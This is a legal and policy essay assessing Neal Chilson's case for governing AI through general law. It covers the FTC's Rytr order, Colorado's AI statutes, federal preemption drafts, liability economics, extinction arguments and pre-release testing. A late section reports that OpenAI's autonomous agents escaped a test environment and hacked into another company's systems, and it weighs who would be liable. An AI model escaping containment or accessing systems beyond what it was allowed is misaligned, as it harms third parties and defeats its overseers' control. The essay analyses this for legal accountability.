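Rytr sells a writing assistant that had a feature for writing product reviews with generative AI. In September 2024 the FTC included the company in a sweep of five AI cases. According to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*, the agency's staff said three of the cases involved old kinds of deception. The Rytr case was more unusual because the FTC pursued the company that made the tool rather than the people who might have posted fake reviews. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation* reports allegations that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews and that the feature's "likely only use" was deception. Rytr settled that December and accepted a ban on offering any service for writing reviews.

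The commission lifted the ban a year later, on 22 December 2025. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* found that the original complaint had not alleged that anyone published a false review written with Rytr, or that Rytr knew or should have known that its customers were breaking the law. The order also found that the tool had honest uses, such as drafting a review for a customer to correct. The unfairness claim failed because the complaint showed no likely substantial injury, and there was also no evidence that any harm outweighed the benefits. The order quotes Andrew Ferguson's dissent from the original case, in which he said that the same theory would condemn makers of pencils, paper and printers.

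This reasoning is close to Chilson's own. The FTC had banned a product because of what customers might do with it, when it should have looked for reviews that had actually misled someone.

The way the FTC reached that result supports him much less. Section 5 and the complaint were the same in both Decembers, but the people running the agency had changed, and Ferguson was now its chairman. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025) notes that only two of the five seats were filled, both by Republicans. No court ruled on either decision. Rytr agreed to the ban and then agreed to its removal, so the commission heard no opposing party the second time. A company with a similar product would learn mainly that the FTC's view of it depends on who wins the presidency.

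The review was not technology-neutral either, because the White House had told the FTC in its AI Action Plan to look for past orders that unduly burdened AI innovation. A company under an equally weak order about another product would not have had this help. It is hard to see why AI should get special relief under general law if it should not face extra duties.

### Algorithmic discrimination and Colorado's law

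Chilson and Thierer (2022), in *The Coming Onslaught of "Algorithmic Fairness" Regulations*, examined the growth of federal, state and international rules meant to stop algorithms from treating people unfairly. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, summarised their concern in *Tech Regulation Will Increasingly Be Driven Through the Prism of Algorithmic Fairness* (2022), on the blog Technology Liberation Front. He accused politicians of both parties of using words like fairness and justice to repackage older plans for regulation, partly to avoid constitutional challenges.

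Colorado passed a prominent law of this kind in 2024, which required both developers and deployers to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Critics argued with early success that the law was unworkable. The newsletter Hyperdimensional's *The EU AI Act Is Coming to America* observed in February 2025 that Colorado still did not know how to implement the law after nearly a year of meetings.

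Colorado repealed the Act on 14 May 2026 and replaced it with SB 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). The new law covers automated decision-making technology. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes it as shifting attention from the technology to its results. That is a step towards Chilson's position, but the law still applies only when a decision involves certain software.

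Its practical effect remains uncertain. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was on hold after the AI company xAI sued over the earlier Act in April. The attorney general published draft rules in October and promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this promise is not binding and gives businesses nothing definite to plan around. He asked that businesses get at least twelve months to comply. Companies therefore still depend on an enforcer's discretion under a law written for AI, as critics complain they do under case-by-case enforcement.

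There is still a good case for special rules about automated decisions. Wang and Barocas (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, separate systems built to predict one outcome, such as whether a tenant will pay rent, from generative models with thousands of uses. They largely agree with Chilson about generative models. A rule covering children's stories, legal drafting and computer code would have to be so general that it would not address what makes each one risky, so they would regulate uses and effects. But systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home raise the same questions about bias, explanation and privacy, so a common set of rules makes sense. A legislature can write rules for these decisions without defining AI.

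Existing law looks weakest on proof. Suppose a woman applies for twenty flats and every landlord refuses her because they all use the same screening software, which wrongly marks her down. She sees only the refusals. To bring a discrimination claim, she would have to learn that the landlords used the software, obtain its results for other applicants and show a pattern among them. Each landlord may know no more than she does. Chilson could support a general duty to explain refusals, whatever tool the landlord used, much as US credit law already requires lenders to give reasons. But that would be a process rule, and he would have to accept that some process rules are needed before anyone can find the harm.

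Civil rights law may also cover less than Chilson's argument requires. Evidence about a system's results fits most naturally into a disparate impact claim, which challenges a neutral practice that harms one group much more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. *Developments in the Law*, a Harvard Law Review survey, notes that some people fear this doctrine is now constitutionally suspect. If courts narrow it, biased models will be harder to challenge under general law, because challengers would have to prove intent to discriminate.

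*Algorithmic fairness* (2025) raises a difficulty with special statutes, which is that a law requiring companies to test for fairness has to specify which definition of fairness they should use. Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from each of two groups, and 60 people in the first group and 42 in the second would repay. A perfect model approves exactly those people. It passes a test based on equal error rates because it makes no errors about either group, but it fails a test based on equal approval rates because it approves the second group only 70 percent as often as the first. Chilson's approach would let a judge decide which comparison matters in a particular case, but the lender has to choose one before it builds the model.

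### Neil Richards's case for technology rules

Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, gave Congress a fuller defence of rules written for new technologies (*Written Testimony of Professor Neil Richards*, 2025). He was arguing against a federal bar on state AI laws, but much of his reasoning also applies to Chilson's preference for general law.

He agrees with Chilson that AI is hard to define but draws the opposite conclusion. AI is a changing group of technologies that companies are adding to almost every computer system, so a ban on state AI regulation could stop states from regulating nearly anything people do with a computer. An exemption for AI would be too broad for the same reason an AI rule would be. This doesn't refute Chilson's case for applying general law, but it is a reason for caution about using that case to justify prohibiting other laws.

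Richards also points to past state laws that required websites to post privacy policies, made companies tell people about data breaches, stopped employers from demanding workers' social media passwords and restricted facial recognition without consent. The American technology industry grew enormously over the same period. He thinks these laws helped, because people won't use products they don't trust, and he claims that without the laws we would still be afraid to enter credit card details online.

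He offers little evidence for that last claim. Online shopping might have grown just as quickly without the state laws, and limits on cardholders' liability for fraud may have reassured customers more. Chilson could also point out that GeoCities made privacy promises in 1998, before any state required a policy, and that the FTC was able to enforce them.

Richards's examples are more persuasive about detection. A person whose bank details leak from a company's server usually can't know until a thief uses them, and may never learn which company was responsible. A breach notice gives them this information, gives the FTC a lead, and gives a court some of the evidence it needs to connect the injury to its cause. Rite Aid's customers received no comparable notice.

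## Where existing law may not reach: developers, states and severe risks

In *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape* (2025), his 2 April testimony to a House subcommittee, Chilson asked Congress for several new statutes, most of which would apply only to AI. Five of his requests concern who is responsible for harm and which government makes the rules.

- Federal preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law on the same matter, would remove "restrictive" state rules on AI.
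- "Negative liability" laws would limit the legal risk that developers of general-purpose models face when other people misuse them.
- A clearer liability framework would separate developers, who build models, from deployers, who put them to a particular use.
- Safe harbours would define a minimal set of practices and protect companies that follow them.
- A "right to compute" would stop governments from restricting computing resources too heavily.

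Chilson presented all of this as a way to protect competition. State legislators had introduced more than 900 AI bills since that year's sessions began. He thought some of them were helpful, but argued that only the largest companies could afford to comply with conflicting state rules. He cited the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that established firms often shape regulation to keep competitors out. The argument is plausible, but Chilson did not estimate the cost of the state bills, and he holds people who allege a privacy harm to a higher standard.

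### Special protection for AI

Preemption is the easiest of these requests to reconcile with technology neutrality. If Congress displaced only rules written for AI, and states could still enforce their laws against fraud, negligence and discrimination, AI companies would face the same law as everyone else. They would also escape any state duty to tell people about automated decisions. Such disclosure matters when people can't otherwise find out who harmed them.

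Limits on AI developers' liability fit a technology-neutral approach much less well. Suppose a fraudster uses a chatbot to write thousands of letters to pensioners, and the victims sue the chatbot's developer. Under ordinary negligence law, a court would ask whether the developer was careless, whether it could have foreseen this misuse and whether the fraudster's crime relieves it of responsibility. The developer would probably win most such cases, so a special limit for AI would change the result mainly where the developer would have lost under the law that applies to everyone else.

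Chilson's best reply would be that a limit of this kind puts responsibility on whoever causes the harm. The fraudster chose the victims and sent the letters, while the developer sold a tool with thousands of honest uses and can't monitor them all. People don't sue the maker of a word processor when someone uses it to write a ransom note. Some developers publish their model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and can't see who runs it. Chilson wants to protect these open models because they help small companies compete. A statute could also spare developers years of lawsuits that they would eventually win.

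This is a good argument for a rule about toolmakers in general. Congress could provide that the maker of a general-purpose tool, whether a word processor or an AI model, is not liable for a customer's crime unless the maker knew about the crime or carelessly made it much more likely. The reply is also less convincing when the developer and the deployer both contribute to the harm. If a bank buys a model with a hidden flaw that leaks customers' account details, the bank deployed the model, but perhaps only the developer could have found the flaw. In his testimony, Chilson doesn't explain how his framework would divide that loss.

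Safe harbours can, by design, excuse a company that caused harm, which is a fault Chilson himself found in process rules. He could reply that no company has to use a safe harbour, but the person who gets hurt has no say in whether the company uses one.

The right to compute covers computing in general, so it is not strictly an AI rule. It would still give computing a protection that other business inputs, such as steel and electricity, don't have.

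### The federal proposals of 2026

President Trump tried to override state AI laws by executive action before Congress had agreed on a statute. His December 2025 order told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge those laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). On 20 March 2026, the White House published a four-page framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

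The framework would leave at least some general state law in place. It advises Congress not to stop states from enforcing generally applicable laws that protect children, such as bans on child sexual abuse material, even where AI generated the material. Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI policy writer who quotes the framework in *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, agreed with this but called it "remarkably narrow". The framework also warns against open-ended liability that could lead to excessive litigation, a worry Chilson shares.

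Chilson publicly supported the framework, signing a letter of 24 March, published by Independent Women (2026), that urged Congress to adopt it. Two weeks later, in *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy* (2026), he compared it to a term sheet shared early in a business deal. A year earlier, he and Smith had sent the administration recommendations in their *Comment on Request for Information* (2025). None of this is evidence that he wrote the framework or that the White House took its terms from him.

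In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI analysed it in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). For three years, the draft would displace state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", but it would exempt generally applicable laws and some activities after deployment. In return, developers of the most advanced models would have to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and submit to independent audits. These are AI-specific process rules, which Chilson usually opposes. His letter and article appeared about two months before the draft, so they don't count as support for it.

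Congress has enacted neither proposal. Jung (2026) argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that preemption would need support from both parties. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill drawn from the June draft, on 23 July. The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their generally applicable laws and their rules for deployers and users.

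Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by 17 September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In November Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. Democrats will control the House from January 2027, so Congress may well move further from what Chilson asked for.

The FTC has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. On 1 July its two commissioners voted to seek comment on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be preempted where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, Broadband Breakfast reported. The proposal should trouble Chilson, because his objection to broad FTC rulemaking would also apply to a policy statement that overrode state legislatures.

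### Developing a model and using one

Chilson's liability framework and the June draft both depend on the distinction between developing a model and using it. The draft defines development as what a developer does before deployment, including training, fine-tuning (further training, often for a narrower purpose) and deciding whether the model is safe enough to release.

A state law might forbid companies to operate chatbots that discuss methods of suicide with children. On its face, such a law regulates use, but if the only reliable way to comply is to retrain the model, it in effect regulates how developers train it. Bullock expects courts to look at this practical effect. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court held that California could not ban the sale of certain pork because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operate, which federal law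 barred states from doing.

On this reading, Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly displace Colorado's replacement for its AI Act and parts of a Texas law, including its ban on developing systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. It is unclear whether child safety laws for chatbots would survive. A few other commentators think the draft would displace only laws on catastrophic risk, like those in California, New York and Illinois. No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so no firm precedent settles the disagreement.

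A company can also be both a developer and a deployer. A hospital that fine-tunes an open model on its own records looks like a deployer, but fine-tuning is on the list of development activities. A company that retrains its chatbot after a complaint is developing a model it has already deployed. Chilson's division works well for a law firm that buys a finished chatbot and misuses it. In harder cases, a court would have to ask who could have prevented the harm, as it would under negligence law anyway.

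### When the harm is larger than the company

Liability makes companies pay after they hurt someone, which gives them a reason to be careful beforehand. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, identified four considerations that determine whether liability or safety regulation works better.

- **Knowledge.** If a company understands a risk better than the regulator does, liability has the advantage because it lets the company choose the precautions.
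- **Ability to pay.** A company can't pay out more than it owns, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent harms larger than that.
- **The chance of escaping a lawsuit.** If victims can't trace a harm to its source, or it appears many years later, the company may never pay.
- **Administrative cost.** Courts mostly have work to do only after harm occurs, while a regulator has to check companies that may never hurt anyone.

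Developers know their own models well and most uses of AI harm nobody, so knowledge and administrative cost generally favour Chilson's approach. It is weaker for severe harms, because a company may be unable to pay for the damage.

Suppose a firm worth $1 billion builds a model that has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion. But the firm can lose no more than the $1 billion it is worth, so its expected liability is $10 million. A $50 million precaution that halved the risk would prevent $500 million in expected harm, but a firm that cared only about money would not buy it, because it would reduce the firm's expected liability by just $5 million.

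A developer worth more than $100 billion would face the full expected liability of $1 billion, so it would buy the precaution. The problem is therefore worst for small firms with powerful models, and Chilson particularly wants to encourage small firms. The FRONTIER Act's duties also vary with the size of the developer and fall mainly on the largest ones, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That is sensible only while the largest developers also have the most dangerous models.

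Chilson's proposed limit on liability for misuse would weaken the incentive further. If a terrorist used the model to cause the $100 billion in damage, the developer might owe nothing, and the terrorist could not pay.

Chilson could answer that developers should carry insurance. But insurers would have to price a risk with almost no history, few would cover $100 billion, and a law requiring insurance would itself regulate developers before any harm occurred. He could also point out that he counts a quantifiable increase in risk as an injury, so the FTC could act before a disaster. But the FTC would then have to prove something like the 1 percent figure without a record of past disasters to calculate it from.

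Shavell concluded that governments should generally use liability and regulation together. He argued that meeting a regulatory standard should not by itself excuse a company from liability, since some companies pose unusual risks and should do more than the standard requires. This is a good argument against Chilson's safe harbours.

### Extinction arguments

Chilson addressed much larger harms in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, his January 2026 review for Reason of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody can fully specify the goals of a superintelligent AI system, and that such a system would kill everyone in pursuit of goals that differ from ours. They want to stop AI research worldwide and ban anyone from owning more than eight of the most advanced AI chips without oversight.

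Chilson's main objection is that the book defines intelligence as both predicting and steering the world, which makes any sufficiently intelligent system dangerous by definition. He separates the two abilities, noting that Google Maps can predict a commute but can't clear the traffic. In his account, large language models only predict, and the parts of AI agents that set goals, plan and act are conventional software that people design and can inspect. He adds that markets, societies and ecosystems would constrain even a superintelligence, which could not predict them well enough to control them.

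The criticism of the definition is fair, but it doesn't show that developers can't combine the two abilities. His description of agents is out of date. Developers now train models on long sequences of actions using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at a task. The trained model does much of the planning itself, and the software around it may do little more than carry out its commands. His point about complex systems is a reasonable argument against total control, but a system can do great damage without total control or the ability to predict the economy, just as a computer virus can shut down hospitals.

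The $100 billion disaster in the example doesn't require a superintelligence either. Chilson accepts cybersecurity, misuse and economic disruption as "real risks" that governance should address. Even if he is entirely right about extinction, he still needs to answer Shavell's argument.

### Government access before release

The government could address severe risks by examining models before their public release. In June 2026 Trump signed an order for a voluntary programme of this kind. Chilson, quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier*, said the order rightly rejected mandatory licensing. He also welcomed its preview period of up to 30 days, down from up to 90 in a leaked draft, but thought significant ambiguities remained.

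Chilson opposes compulsory approval. In comments published by Encode, an AI policy group, he said it "would create a false sense of security", because laboratory tests can reveal only a limited amount about a technology that people will use in many settings. That is a good reason not to rely on testing alone, but a test can still catch a flaw that would be dangerous in every setting, and a developer can keep watching for problems after release.

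Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from public use. The model returned on 1 July, according to an October article in Lawfare. The Center for American Progress argues that the administration's actions together amount to a licensing regime.

Congress did not write the export control laws with advanced AI models in mind. Bullock argues that officials improvised because they had no suitable statute, and that Anthropic got "no due process" as a result. Chilson could object that export controls require permission before anyone has been harmed, a requirement he dislikes. But the episode suggests that if Congress passes no law on dangerous models, officials will use whatever general powers they have. A statute could at least set out what evidence they need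 and give the company a chance to respond.

### The July 2026 intrusion

In July 2026, swarms of autonomous AI agents created by OpenAI hacked into another company's systems, as Barrett (2026) recounts in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*. Reuters reported in December that OpenAI had disclosed that its agents got out of a test environment. Chilson's latest known statement on AI policy, his House testimony of 30 June 2026, predates the intrusion, so any account of how his approach would handle it is an inference.

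OpenAI both built and ran the agents in this case, so there is no need to divide responsibility between developer and deployer. Chilson's limit on liability for misuse by others would not protect the company, because no outsider misused the agents. Under his principle that whoever causes the harm should answer for it, OpenAI would be responsible. It is also large enough to pay for a good deal of damage.

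Proving a violation is harder. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and, for example, takes information from it. An AI agent is not a legal person, so prosecutors would have to show that somebody at OpenAI intended the access, which would be very difficult if staff did not mean the agents to leave the test. The company whose systems the agents entered could bring a civil claim under the Act, typically by showing losses of at least $5,000 within a year. It would also have to prove intent, and the Act rules out claims for negligently designed software.

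A negligence claim under state law looks more promising because it doesn't require intent. The company would have to prove that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, was careless in containing or monitoring the agents, and so caused a loss that the law compensates. Many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, so the company might not be able to recover the cost of investigating the break-in unless the agents had also damaged something.

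The FTC could consider an unfairness case, but it would have to show substantial injury to consumers. That might be possible if the agents exposed customers' personal information, but would be much harder if they only caused another business to lose time and money. A deception case would need a misleading claim to consumers, such as a false assurance about how safely OpenAI tests its agents.

In a negligence case, the most important evidence would be OpenAI's records of how it set up the test and when staff noticed a problem. A victim can demand such records once it has sued, but it has to know whom to sue. OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done, but if another developer kept quiet about a similar break-in, the victim might never learn who was responsible. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents.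 But California's definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so it may not cover a break-in that only costs another company money.
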